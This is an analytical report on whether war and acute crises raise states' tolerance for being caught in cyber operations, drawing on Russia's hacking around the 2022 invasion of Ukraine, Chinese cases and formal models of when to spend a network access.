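# How war and acute crisis change a state's willingness to be caught in cyber operations

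## What it means for a state to be caught hacking

Cyber operations are intrusions into other people's computer systems or attacks on them, and states have used them against one another for decades. In espionage, the intruder reads an adversary's secrets, ideally for years. In theft, the intruder copies something valuable in its own right, such as a product design, to use at home. In sabotage, the attacker destroys data or stops machines. A single access, meaning a working way into the target's systems, can often serve any of these purposes, so states also practise pre-positioning, which means gaining access in peacetime in case they want it in a war.

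Governments that hack mostly keep quiet about it, or deny it when accused. It is less clear whether they care as much about being caught once a war has started or looks close. Most of the evidence comes from Russia's operations around its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. China's conduct towards Taiwan provides a comparison from acute crises, which are confrontations in which leaders think war is possible soon but the main parties have not begun to fight. Armed conflict begins when the fighting does, and anything quieter than an acute crisis counts as peacetime, however hostile. These labels fit Russia and Ukraine badly before 2022, because Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and fighting in eastern Ukraine had continued since then, though the years just before the invasion were quieter.

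Five organisations do most of the hacking this report covers. The GRU is Russia's military intelligence service, and Western governments blame it for the country's best-known acts of sabotage. The FSB, Russia's security service, first focused on domestic affairs but has increasingly turned to work abroad, according to *The Cyber Dimensions of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Grossman, Kaminska and colleagues, 2023), a report on a closed workshop of officials, academics and security analysts. The SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, specialises in long, quiet espionage. China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) is a civilian service that handles both foreign intelligence and domestic security. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own cyber units.

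### Detection, attribution, public exposure, acknowledgement

"Getting caught" can mean any of four things, and a state may mind one of them a good deal more than another.

Detection happens when the victim or a third party notices the intrusion, whether or not anyone knows who did it. The Russian security company Kaspersky described the spyware Careto in February 2014, but as far as the public knew, its operator remained unidentified for years. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) lists the clues to its origin: Spanish-language settings on the machines that produced the code and Spanish slang in the code itself. A competent impostor can plant such traces fairly easily, and Kaspersky named no government.

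Attribution is a judgement, private or public, that a particular state is responsible, and it can be more or less certain. In 1998 American investigators noticed that spies were copying files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, in a series of break-ins that became known as Moonlight Maze. Digital traces alone did not settle who was behind them. Defense Department analysts also used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead imagery of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They became reasonably sure that the Russian government was responsible. The certainty needed depends on how the attribution will be used. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that attribution means different things depending on what the decision-maker wants to do. Knowing which machine an attack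 comes from may be enough to block it, but imposing sanctions requires knowing which government is responsible.

A victim can reach that judgement and keep it private. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an air strike. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrians did not at first admit that an attack had happened, let alone accuse Israel. A government with no good way to hit back may only look weak if it names the culprit. Similar hacking cases surely exist, but they are hard to document because outsiders cannot tell whether a silent victim is ignorant or pretending to be.

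Public exposure means that both the operation and the state held responsible for it become publicly known. Between 2014 and 2015, hackers took the personal records of some 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. It became common knowledge that China was responsible, but China denied any involvement and the matter went no further. The victim usually decides whether to make an attribution public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* therefore separates establishing what happened from deliberately telling the public who did it. But security companies can expose an operation whether or not a government wants them to. In June 2014, the American firm CrowdStrike published findings that traced one set of intrusions to a People's Liberation Army building in Shanghai, partly through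 one hacker's online photo album.

A state acknowledges a cyber operation when it says, or plainly hints, that it was responsible. Current and former American officials, speaking anonymously, took responsibility for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, add that an attacker can also acknowledge an operation privately, by leaving a signature that only the victim can read. *#SorryNotSorry* (2021) examines states that neither confirm nor deny, and concludes that their non-comments and "non-denial denials" make cyber operations more useful than most scholars had thought. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that a sponsor can be apparent without being acknowledged, as Russia was in Ukraine in 2014, when its denials convinced few people. The lack of a confession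 is therefore weak evidence that a state tried hard to stay hidden.

A state identified as the source of a cyberattack loses tools and may also face sanctions, retaliation, damaged relations and perhaps escalation. This report calls those further consequences the exposure penalty. Edwards and colleagues model the penalty as a game in which an attacker gains G from an attack. A "vulnerable" attacker loses l if the victim blames it, while blame does no harm to an attacker that is not vulnerable. If the victim is confident enough to accuse it, a vulnerable attacker should attack only when G is greater than l. An attacker that is not vulnerable should always attack, however good the victim is at attribution. In the model, victims rarely gain much from getting better at attribution, and attacks are deterred by reducing the attacker's gain or increasing the penalty.

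In this report, exposure tolerance means how much risk of detection, attribution and public exposure a state accepts for a given gain. If a government takes a bigger risk for a much bigger gain, its exposure tolerance may not have changed.

### Before the payoff and after it

Poznansky and Perkoski argue that secrecy is close to a technical necessity while a state prepares an operation, because a victim with warning can fix the vulnerability. Hiding the sponsor afterwards is a political choice, so a state can take great care to conceal its preparations and then make no effort to hide its responsibility.

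Sabotage shows most clearly the difference between being detected before an operation achieves its aim and being detected afterwards. In August 2012 a wiper (malware that destroys data or makes devices unusable) called Shamoon disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Detection a day earlier might have defeated the attack, but whoever was behind it must have known it would be discovered afterwards. The same was true of the attack on Viasat's satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine. Stuxnet, by contrast, wore out centrifuges over months or years, so its operators needed the Iranians to keep blaming faulty equipment. Researchers traced its first versions to November 2005, and it was discovered in 2010. For most of that time, detection would have come before most or all of the damage was done.

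Espionage yields information over time, so a spy who is caught keeps what he has already taken but loses what he would have collected next. Rid and Buchanan therefore treat damage as a clue to purpose. Saboteurs try to do as much direct damage to the victim as they can, while spies avoid it so that they can keep collecting.

Theft is more like sabotage than it seems, because a thief who wants one particular thing needs secrecy only until he has a complete copy. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are an example. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and a developer that discovers the theft a day later cannot take the copy back. Discovery may still make the theft less valuable if it gives the developer's government time to react.

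Even when an operation is detected late, the attacker usually loses something. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an attacker that disrupts a network risks losing the intelligence it was collecting there. Operators also reuse methods, according to the study, so one compromised operation can compromise others. How much this matters compared with an immediate gain is a question for the formal models. The length of time a secret has to last also matters. Cormac and Aldrich cite a British cabinet secretary who complained after the Second World War that covert operations in peacetime had to stay deniable for far longer than wartime ones, which had only needed to protect the agents for a short while.

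### Willingness, haste and carelessness

When investigators identify the service behind an intrusion, it has often made a mistake, so identification alone does not show that the service was willing to be caught. According to de Buchet's *Crisis of Secrecy* (2025), the GRU issued its operatives with consecutively numbered passports for nearly a decade, so anyone who identified one officer had a lead on the rest. The PLA officers whom American prosecutors indicted in 2014 kept such regular hours that their control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan's rule of thumb is that bureaucratic organisations with experienced staff make fewer mistakes than lone activists. That may hold for individual slips, but both cases suggest that bureaucracies also produce regularities, which are just as useful to an investigator.

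Haste is harder to classify. Every operation trades speed against stealth, so leaders who want an effect quickly and know that the rush will leave traces have accepted a higher risk of exposure, which counts as tolerance. But the hurry may come from inside the service. Some participants in the workshop that Grossman and colleagues report thought that the GRU's high wartime tempo might reflect its need to prove its worth to Russia's leaders after years of rapid growth. An officer's cutting corners to impress his superiors is little evidence of what the state as a whole would accept. The size of the damage doesn't settle that question either. NotPetya, malware that Russian-linked hackers launched against Ukrainian companies in 2017, disrupted shipping and logistics around the world, and the attackers may have intended that, not cared, or failed to foresee it.

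Several things an outsider can observe help to tell these explanations apart:

- Timing. A blunder can happen on any day. If a service leaves its accesses quiet for months and then spends them conspicuously as a crisis breaks or an invasion begins, somebody probably decided that the moment was worth it. Deadlines bunch mistakes together as well, so timing is suggestive and no more.
- Choice of target. Some targets make discovery certain, or make it likely that the damage will spill into third countries. A merely careless service has no reason to prefer them. Restraint is informative too: some of the workshop's participants thought that the GRU would attack a hospital if told to, while others suspected that it might hold back for fear of escalation with NATO.
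- Effort spent on cover. Certain precautions serve the mission itself, because without them an alarm would go off too early. Others, such as falsifying records to mislead a later investigation, only protect the attacker's identity. Rid and Buchanan note that the second sort are harder and much less common, and that an attacker's use of them can betray a fear of reprisal. A service that takes the mission-critical precautions and skips the rest looks like one that dreads early detection and can live with attribution. It may also just be short of time or skill.
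- Repetition after exposure. Offenders sometimes abort an operation or change their tactics once somebody names them in public. If a service carries on with the same methods against the same kind of target, ignorance is no longer an excuse, though institutional inertia still might be.
- Conduct in quieter periods. This is the comparison that matters most, because the question is about change. Russia had a reputation for recklessness in cyberspace well before 2022. China's hack of Microsoft Exchange, the email software, which Poznansky (2021), in *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, calls "indiscriminate", came to light in early 2021 with no war or acute crisis to explain it. A noisy Chinese operation during a Taiwan crisis would not, on its own, show that the crisis had changed anything. The comparison has to be with the same service, too: an SVR that stays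 quiet in wartime says nothing about the GRU.

All of these signs come from detected operations. The CSIS study assumes that documented incidents are representative of undetected ones. This is a common assumption, but it is shaky here because the operations a state most wanted to hide are the most likely to be missing. War also changes which operations are detected. Western companies and governments watched Ukrainian networks far more closely after the invasion, while Ukraine chose what to show them and said little about the military side. A rise in the number of known Russian operations could therefore come from more operations, sloppier ones or better observation, even if Russia's attitude to exposure had not changed.

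The first question is whether armed conflict or an acute crisis raises a state's exposure tolerance at all. If it does, the change may apply to a wiper attack that is noticed within the hour but not to covert access to a ministry's network for spying. War might lower the penalty for being caught, because sanctions already in force cannot deter a second time, or because a government already under bombardment has little left to threaten. It might instead raise the gain so far that a state accepts a penalty it still fears. Strictly speaking, this second case is not a change in tolerance. The victim would have trouble telling the two cases apart, but they lead to different forecasts for a crisis before fighting starts, when most of the penalties are still to come.

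## How high the stakes must be before a state risks losing an access

A state may leave an access to an adversary's network unused because it fears the exposure penalty, or because it is saving the access for a more important day. The victim will probably close the access after its first conspicuous use. Outsiders see the same inactivity in both cases. The difference matters once a war starts, because a state that was only saving its accesses may use many of them at once without having become any less afraid of exposure.

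Saving an access is also risky. Victims replace software, change passwords and sometimes find the intruder, so an access can disappear before the state has used it. This seems to support two opposite policies, saving an access for the moment of greatest need and using it before it is lost.

### From double agents to malware

States faced this problem before hacking existed. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) treated double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons as resources of one kind, because using any of them to surprise an enemy risks revealing it. He mentions one author's claim that the British let the German air raid on Coventry in 1940 succeed to avoid revealing that they could read German ciphers. He also notes that two historians rejected the claim.

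Axelrod illustrated the choice with a dice game in which the player pays for each roll, can stop at any point, and collects a sum that depends on the last number rolled. His results fit a cost of $3.50 per roll and a payout of $3 for each spot on the final roll. Stopping at the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better makes $8.25, the best possible average. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost more than the six pays.

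Thirty-five years later Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this argument to hacking. Their model has one decision-maker, one access and a series of periods, which they take to be years. In each period the decision-maker sees what is at stake and either uses the access or saves it. Five quantities matter:

- s, the stakes: what the state would gain by using the access now. It knows today's stakes and how often stakes of each size tend to occur, but not when they will occur.
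- S, stealth: the probability that the access will still work next year if the state uses it now.
- P, persistence: the probability that it will still work next year if the state leaves it alone.
- w, the discount factor: how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
- T, the threshold: the lowest stakes at which the state will use the access.

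S measures whether the access survives, not whether the victim notices anything, so "stealth" is a slightly misleading name. A victim that detects an attack still has to find the flaw, work out how the malware used it and repair it. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the attacker can keep using the same weapon in the meantime, against the same target or others. S can therefore be well above zero even for an attack that is easy to detect.

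Axelrod and Iliev offer benchmarks for these probabilities. Attacks that used zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, lasted 312 days on average. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which suggests a P close to 1 for an access that depends on one such flaw. But an access often needs several flaws, or a human insider as well. If it needs four flaws and each independently has a 90% chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four last is only about two-thirds.

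The value of an access, V, is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, and G(T) is the average gain in the years when they do. In those years the state collects the gain and keeps an access that survives with probability S. In other years it collects nothing and keeps an access that survives with probability P. V appears on both sides because an access that survives is worth as much at the start of next year as it was at the start of this one. Solving for V gives:

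V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. Axelrod and Iliev find it by trying each one, but a simpler rule follows from their equation, although they do not state it. Using the access now is worth s + wSV, and saving it is worth wPV. The state should therefore use it now if

s > w(P − S)V

P − S is how much using the access raises the risk of losing it. The right-hand side is what the state can expect to lose later by acting today.

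The rule explains why persistence (P) makes an access's owner more patient and stealth (S) makes the owner less patient, even though both make the access more valuable. When the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and using an access halves its chance of survival, Axelrod and Iliev find that the best threshold rises from 1 when P is 0.1 to 4 when P is 1. With P fixed at 0.8, the threshold falls from 3 when S is 0.1 to 1 when S is 0.7, because an owner who can use an access repeatedly has little reason to wait.

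### A worked example

In international politics a few events matter far more than the rest, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, each equally likely. They don't work out the results for this case. Suppose w is 0.9, P is 0.9 and S is 0.1, which describes a well-hidden access that one loud attack would almost certainly end. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real operation.

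| Use the access when stakes are at least | Chance of that in a given year | Average gain when used | Value of the access (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 67% | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| 8 | 50% | 18.7 | 17.0 |
| 16 | 33% | 24.0 | 18.6 |
| 32 | 17% | 32.0 | 17.2 |

The best threshold is 16. The rule gives the same result, since w(P − S)V is 0.9 × 0.8 × 18.6, or about 13.4, which means stakes of 16 justify using the access and stakes of 8 do not. An owner who waits for stakes of 32 has a one-in-three chance of losing the access before using it, compared with one in six for an owner who will use it at stakes of 16 or more.

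Suppose the defenders start hunting for intruders and P falls to 0.3. The best threshold then drops from 16 to 4, which illustrates the "use it or lose it" argument. If the owner kept its threshold at 16, more than half the time it would lose the access before using it.

Leaders may also stop caring much about next year, perhaps because they expect the conflict to be settled this year. If P stays at 0.9 but w falls to 0.5, the best threshold is 8.

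In both cases the state accepts the same risk for a smaller gain, so its exposure tolerance, as defined here, has risen even though it fears exposure as much as before. If the threshold instead stays at 16 and a war raises the stakes from 4 to 32, the state uses an access it had been saving, but its tolerance has not changed.

The best threshold also depends on how the state uses the access. Suppose it quietly reads documents and has an 80% chance of keeping the access afterwards. With S at 0.8 and P back at 0.9, the best threshold is 4. This is one reason states spy in ordinary years but hold off on sabotage through the same kind of access.

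A more alert victim can give an intruder reason to wait rather than hurry. If better monitoring catches active intruders but seldom finds dormant ones, S might fall from 0.8 to 0.1 while P slips only from 0.9 to 0.8. The best threshold then rises from 4 to 16, so the intruder should wait. Greater alertness creates pressure to act only if it threatens dormant accesses.

Axelrod made a related point about war in a 1979 footnote. If the yearly risk of losing a resource is constant, the resource is more likely to survive until the next opportunity in war than in peacetime, because opportunities come more often. When the stakes in the example change every month instead of every year, with the same annual rates of discounting and decay and the same S of 0.1 for each use, the best threshold rises from 16 to 32. War can therefore make a state wait for higher stakes before risking a particular access,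 unless the defenders' efforts or the leaders' impatience outweigh the effect.

### Adding the cost of exposure

Axelrod and Iliev say the gain from using an access should take account of losses, such as the political effects of breaking an international norm, and will depend on whether the two sides are already in armed combat. They do not give the exposure penalty a separate term or work out what follows from these two points.

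The model can easily be extended to include a penalty for exposure. Suppose that each use of the access has a 0.8 probability of bringing a penalty C. The average penalty is 0.8C, and the rule is then to use the access now if s > w(P − S)V + 0.8C, where V is redefined as the value of the access after allowing for the penalty. The table gives the results for w = 0.9 and S = 0.1.

| Penalty (C) | Persistence (P) | Stakes must exceed | Best threshold |
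|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 15.2 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 22.2 | 32 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 16.6 | 32 |

A penalty of 20 raises the threshold from 16 to 32, so the state uses the access only in the most important sixth of cases. War might cut the penalty to 5, which would return the threshold to 16. If the defenders were also hunting, so that P was 0.3, the threshold would fall to 8.

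Hunting alone does not have that effect. With C at 20 and P at 0.3, the best threshold is still 32, because a state should never use an access when the stakes are lower than the penalty it expects, even if it would otherwise soon lose the access. Edwards and colleagues' game of blame gives a similar result for vulnerable attackers. The pressure to use an access or lose it matters most when the penalty is already small.

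These thresholds move in jumps because the example has only six levels of stakes. At C = 20 and P = 0.3, the stakes must exceed 16.6, so a slightly smaller penalty would make 16 enough. The direction in which a threshold moves is therefore more reliable than its exact value.

The extension also assumes that the only risk in saving an access is losing it. But a victim can find a dormant intruder, identify the state behind it and punish that state for the intrusion alone. Waiting therefore also carries some of the risk of exposure, and a thorough search by the victim gives the intruding state more reason to use the access than the table suggests.

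In some operations, being caught may even benefit the state. A state that wants to show it can hit back gains nothing if the victim blames a technical fault, so it wants at least some exposure.

### Stuxnet, Saudi Aramco and two Chinese cases

Axelrod and Iliev compare their model with four historical cases, but they don't estimate the probabilities or apply the equation to any of them.

Axelrod and Iliev think that Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days. Its stealth was good because it sped some centrifuges up in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them at once, and kept the control panel from showing the change. By their count, it avoided detection for 17 months. The stakes were high for the United States and Israel because delaying Iran's enrichment programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a nuclear weapon. Low persistence, good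 stealth and high stakes all favour early use, which Axelrod and Iliev conclude is "apparently just what happened".

The conclusion is plausible, but the case is a weak test because all three factors point the same way. It is also hard to know what counts as early, because outsiders cannot tell when the access was ready or what opportunities its owners passed up. The immediate benefit was modest. The attack disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges, but repairs were finished within two months and the delay was perhaps six months. The code also escaped, and the attack set a precedent for industrial sabotage. Axelrod and Iliev suspect that the attackers underestimated the harm from both.

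The Shamoon attack on Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, is closer to the kind of operation that a crisis might produce. The malware never reached the company's critical infrastructure, which was on separate networks, and the clean-up was complete within four days. Axelrod and Iliev rate the malware's stealth as low, which in their model is a reason to wait. But the attackers did not wait, and mistakes in the program suggested haste. The model predicts immediate use when the stakes are high enough, and Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran's leaders wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that they were not passive after Stuxnet.

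The main evidence that the stakes were high enough is that the attack took place, and an observer could explain any early attack this way. If Iran meant the attack as a show of strength, exposure may have been partly a benefit, in which case the attack is weak evidence of how Iran would treat an operation it wanted to hide.

The Chinese cases have similar problems. Axelrod and Iliev ask why the Chinese army spied on American companies so often, at moderate stakes and with only moderate stealth, when it could have saved its accesses for later. They suggest the army may have expected the accesses to expire soon, or expected some careless targets not to notice for years, but they have no evidence to show which explanation is right.

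The last case is China's halt to exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. It began in September 2010, two weeks after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands. China supplied 97% of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. China never acknowledged a political purpose, though the timing left little doubt that it had one. China's ability to cut off exports had high persistence and very low stealth, so under the model it should have been saved for a dispute with much higher stakes. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too soon.

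They may be right. But if conduct that fits the model counts as support and conduct that doesn't fit counts as a mistake, the cases cannot test whether the model describes how states behave. The model is more useful for working out what a state should do given certain beliefs, after which one can look for independent evidence that its leaders held them. The rare-earths episode is also a warning for anyone forecasting conduct in a crisis, because a government under pressure used up a valuable resource on a fairly small dispute.

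### Paulson and Griffin's objections

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call the earlier model an excellent start but think it impractical. They complain that it never properly defines the stakes, and that people in a polarised political system treat every situation as high-stakes. This seriously limits the model's use for predicting behaviour, because a threshold of 16 can't distinguish between disputes if leaders describe every one as a 32.

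They also object that the model leaves out losses, such as the damage to US-German relations after the discovery that someone, allegedly the Americans, had been bugging Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Counting only gains may make it seem best to use cyber weapons "early and often".

Another objection is that Axelrod and Iliev treat each year's stakes as random and independent of the previous year's. Paulson and Griffin argue that future stakes depend on current ones, and that a decision-maker needs a date for an attack more than a threshold for the stakes.

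Their alternative therefore drops the threshold and calculates the value of launching an attack at a particular time, τ:

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ_{t>τ} w^t [E[G(t)] S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] (1 − S^(t−τ))]

The first term is the gain on the day of the launch, discounted for time and for the chance that the weapon no longer works by then. The sum covers every later period. The attacker keeps collecting the gain G while the operation survives, and suffers the loss L, a negative number, in each period after the victim discovers it.

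Paulson and Griffin first suppose that the gain on launch day is the same whenever the launch happens, and that later gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate. They prove that the attacker should then launch immediately or never. This makes sense, since if no better day is coming there is nothing to wait for, and the only question is whether the operation is worth its eventual cost. Axelrod and Iliev had similarly found that an owner facing constant stakes should use an access as soon and as long as possible, but their model gives no reason for never using it. (The formula has an odd feature: persistence reduces only the launch-day gain, so later gains and losses still arrive even if the weapon had stopped working before the launch. Correcting this does not change the result.)

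They then let the gain move up or down at random each period and simulate 10,000 histories of ten periods. The best launch date is usually the last when the gain moves by 5, but usually around the first when it moves by 50. They infer that uncertainty about future gains can explain early attacks.

I would not put much weight on this inference. The best launch date in each simulated history was calculated after the whole path was known, whereas a real leader has to decide without knowing how the crisis will turn out, so the results don't provide a rule that anyone could have followed. The direction of the effect isn't consistent either. With values meant to represent Stuxnet, an immediate launch was always best when the steps were small, but only about 35% of the time when they were larger.

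One explanation of the Aramco attack is that Iran saw either a very large gain or a very uncertain future. If gains and losses are constant and the loss in each period after discovery is 2, immediate use makes sense when the gain is above 11.3. This threshold accounts for the losses after discovery, but Iran's gain is still a guess inferred from its decision to attack.

### When today's stakes predict tomorrow's

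The objection about time matters most in a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* lists three core attributes of a crisis: strategic import, the salience of time and the probability of war. The first raises the current stakes, while the other two affect what leaders expect to happen next. A model that draws the stakes independently each time cannot capture those expectations. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that stakes may depend on what came before and that this matters over very short intervals, but they leave this dependence out of their model.

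In the earlier worked example, with P at 0.9 and no exposure penalty, the stakes are 16, enough to justify using the access in an ordinary year. But suppose the state is in a crisis, and in the next period either a war breaks out, with stakes of 32, or things return to normal. If leaders think the chance of war is above about 24%, they should wait. If a war would raise the stakes to 100, a chance of just over 4% is enough to justify waiting. The prospect of a more important use can therefore lead a state to hold back an access during a crisis, when an outsider might expect the state to use it.

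Waiting makes sense only if the access is likely to survive. If the defenders' search has cut the chance of survival, P, to 0.3, the state should use the access when the stakes are 16, even if it is certain that they will rise to 32 next. A state that expects war should therefore compare how fast the stakes are rising with how fast its accesses are disappearing. The result will differ between accesses, even within one service and one crisis.

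Axelrod noted in 1979 that when one period's conditions influence the next, the best rule need not be a threshold. A state might reasonably use an access during an isolated scare but save it during a worsening crisis with the same stakes. Silence in a crisis is therefore poor evidence of a low tolerance for exposure, because the state may expect to need the access soon.

The reasons for waiting disappear once leaders have chosen a date for war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that a cyberattack may have to be timed to fit a ground invasion, even if no cyber commander would have picked that moment. Axelrod pointed out that stakes depend on how relevant a resource is to an event as well as on how important the event is, so a resource for surprising an enemy's tanks is worth little in an air battle. An access that could disrupt a defender's communications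 in the first hours of an invasion may be worth much less a week later, in which case there is no point in saving it. But an access to a ministry's email may stay useful throughout the war.

All these calculations treat the opponent as passive. Axelrod and Iliev say that a fuller treatment would let both sides attack and learn from each other. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how each side's fear of the other's fear might compound, making a surprise attack more likely than their original motives would. Something similar could happen with accesses. If each side expects the other to strike early, both search their networks harder, and each search gives the other side a reason to use its accesses before it loses them. The effect would be weaker if both sides had many accesses or could replace them quickly.

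Defenders may also draw the wrong conclusion from a quiet period. Axelrod and Iliev warn them against judging their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be holding its best accesses for something bigger. Axelrod wrote in a 1979 paper that leaders may be too confident that they can predict an opponent just when the stakes become large. On this reasoning, even a long record of restraint in crises is weak evidence of what a state would do on the first day of a war.

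## Why war can make identification cheaper, and when it does not

In the worked example built on Axelrod and Iliev's model, a war that cut the exposure penalty from 20 to 5 lowered the stakes needed to justify using an access by about a third. That cut was only an assumption. Five arguments might justify it:

- A state already under heavy sanctions has little left to lose.
- Everybody will know who did it anyway.
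- A state at war may want the credit.
- Commanders care about speed, and war gives them more control over hacking.
- Leaders who expect to lose take bigger risks.

Only the argument about sanctions directly concerns the size of the penalty. A state that wants credit would get some benefit from exposure, while impatient commanders and desperate leaders may face the same penalty as before but give it less weight. War could therefore make a state careless about one kind of exposure but no less careful about another.

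### Little left to lose

The threat of punishment deters a government from hacking only if being caught would add to the punishment it already faces. Foreign banks that have already cut a government off cannot do so again, and a government that has ordered an invasion faces far heavier reprisals for the invasion than for a hack.

The same reasoning applies to a country under attack. Emily Otto, a fellow at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, told The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, that Ukrainian hacking was unlikely to change the course of the war because Moscow was already fully committed to its aims. She thought it might provoke some hacking in return. JP Castellanos, a former cyber operator at US Central Command, was more worried about retaliation, though he conceded that the all-out Russian cyber campaign many expected had not come.

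But governments rarely run out of sanctions to impose. The European Union kept adopting new packages against Russia for years after the 2022 invasion. A sanctioned government usually also hopes to have the sanctions lifted, and each new offence gives its opponents a reason to keep them.

Iran was already under heavy sanctions when it attacked Albanian government systems with a wiper in 2022. Albania responded by expelling the Iranian ambassador, according to *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. An embassy in Tirana is a small loss for Iran, but the case shows that a heavily sanctioned state can still be punished further.

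Neutral states are a bigger problem for the argument. In the workshop that Grossman and colleagues report, participants observed that very few countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia had joined the sanctions on Russia. Russia was also courting smaller states in the United Nations working group that negotiates rules for cyberspace. It could still lose those relationships, and it needed them more because the West had cut it off. Sanctions may therefore make a state less worried about being caught by the countries that imposed them, but more worried about being caught harming anyone else.

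### When everybody knows anyway

If a capital loses power during an enemy missile attack, its residents will blame the enemy without waiting for a forensic report. Hiding the attacker's identity then seems pointless, and it can be pointless even in a supposedly secret war. Cormac and Aldrich relate that when Britain ran covert operations against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the mid-1960s, President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people in charge, which suggests he knew who they were.

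An obvious culprit has less reason to hide, but its attacks are, if anything, harder to justify because it is more likely to be blamed. In the worked example, with a penalty of 20, raising the chance of blame from 0.8 to certainty raises the stakes needed to justify an attack from 22.2 to 24.6. This argument can therefore explain why a state at war would skip false trails and borrowed identities, but not why it would attack more often.

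A state that will be punished whether it attacks or not is an exception. Suspicion alone seldom puts a state in that position. When much of Venezuela lost power in 2019, President Nicolás Maduro accused the United States of a cyberattack. Most experts blamed the country's decaying grid, specifically a fire that had destroyed transmission lines, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, an earlier 2026 commentary. The accusation seems to have done Washington little harm, because few outsiders believed it. A state that is blamed for everything has less to lose from a real attack only if the false accusations also harm it.

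The argument also treats everyone who might find out as one audience. An enemy in the field can act on a strong suspicion, but a distant government asked to impose sanctions may want proof, or an excuse to do nothing. British officials recognised this in 1964, when they distinguished "untraceable" secret operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, nobody could prove British involvement and ideally nobody would suspect it. In a deniable one, there might be tenable evidence against Britain, but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations.

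Deniable operations fooled few of their targets, so the denial must have had some other use. Discussing Russia, Cormac and Aldrich suggest that when a state is exposed but does not acknowledge its role, a slow-moving alliance such as NATO finds it harder to agree on a response, whereas an open admission would invite condemnation and retaliation. Even a weak cover story can therefore be useful if it gives reluctant governments a reason not to act.

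### Wanting the credit

Poznansky and Perkoski argue in *War on the Rocks* that whether a state claims an attack depends largely on whether it needs the victim to do something. A spy doesn't need the victim's cooperation, and neither does a saboteur who only wants a machine to stop. Claiming the operation would risk their access for no benefit.

A state trying to coerce another can claim a past cyberattack to make a vague threat of future ones more believable. It can't usefully threaten a specific attack, because the victim would fix the flaw that the attack relies on.

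Cyber operations that benefit from credit and those that do not are both common in war. An invader that disables an army's radios wants to stop its communications and gains nothing from being identified. A government that is trying to wear down the enemy's population, or to persuade its leaders to negotiate, may want them to know who turned off the heating. The wish for credit should therefore raise exposure tolerance only for some wartime operations.

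Domestic audiences may also affect leaders' willingness to be identified. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy was astonished that his approval rating had risen to 82%, apparently because the fiasco made him look like a man of action. In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) offers an alternative to explanations based on risk, arguing that covert action serves the stories about threats that matter to the audiences leaders depend on for power. If he is right, a public frightened or angered by war could make leaders more willing to be seen hacking, even if every foreign penalty stayed the same.

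But a state can often get the credit without admitting involvement. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that British intelligence was arming the Afghan resistance. Officials reasoned that a denial would take pressure off the Soviet Union and expose the government to criticism at home for not backing its words with action. The hint had fewer drawbacks than an admission, and it even made Britain's role look larger than it was.

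Hints don't always reach the people they are meant for. British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s partly as a signal, but communication inside the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids didn't have the intended effect.

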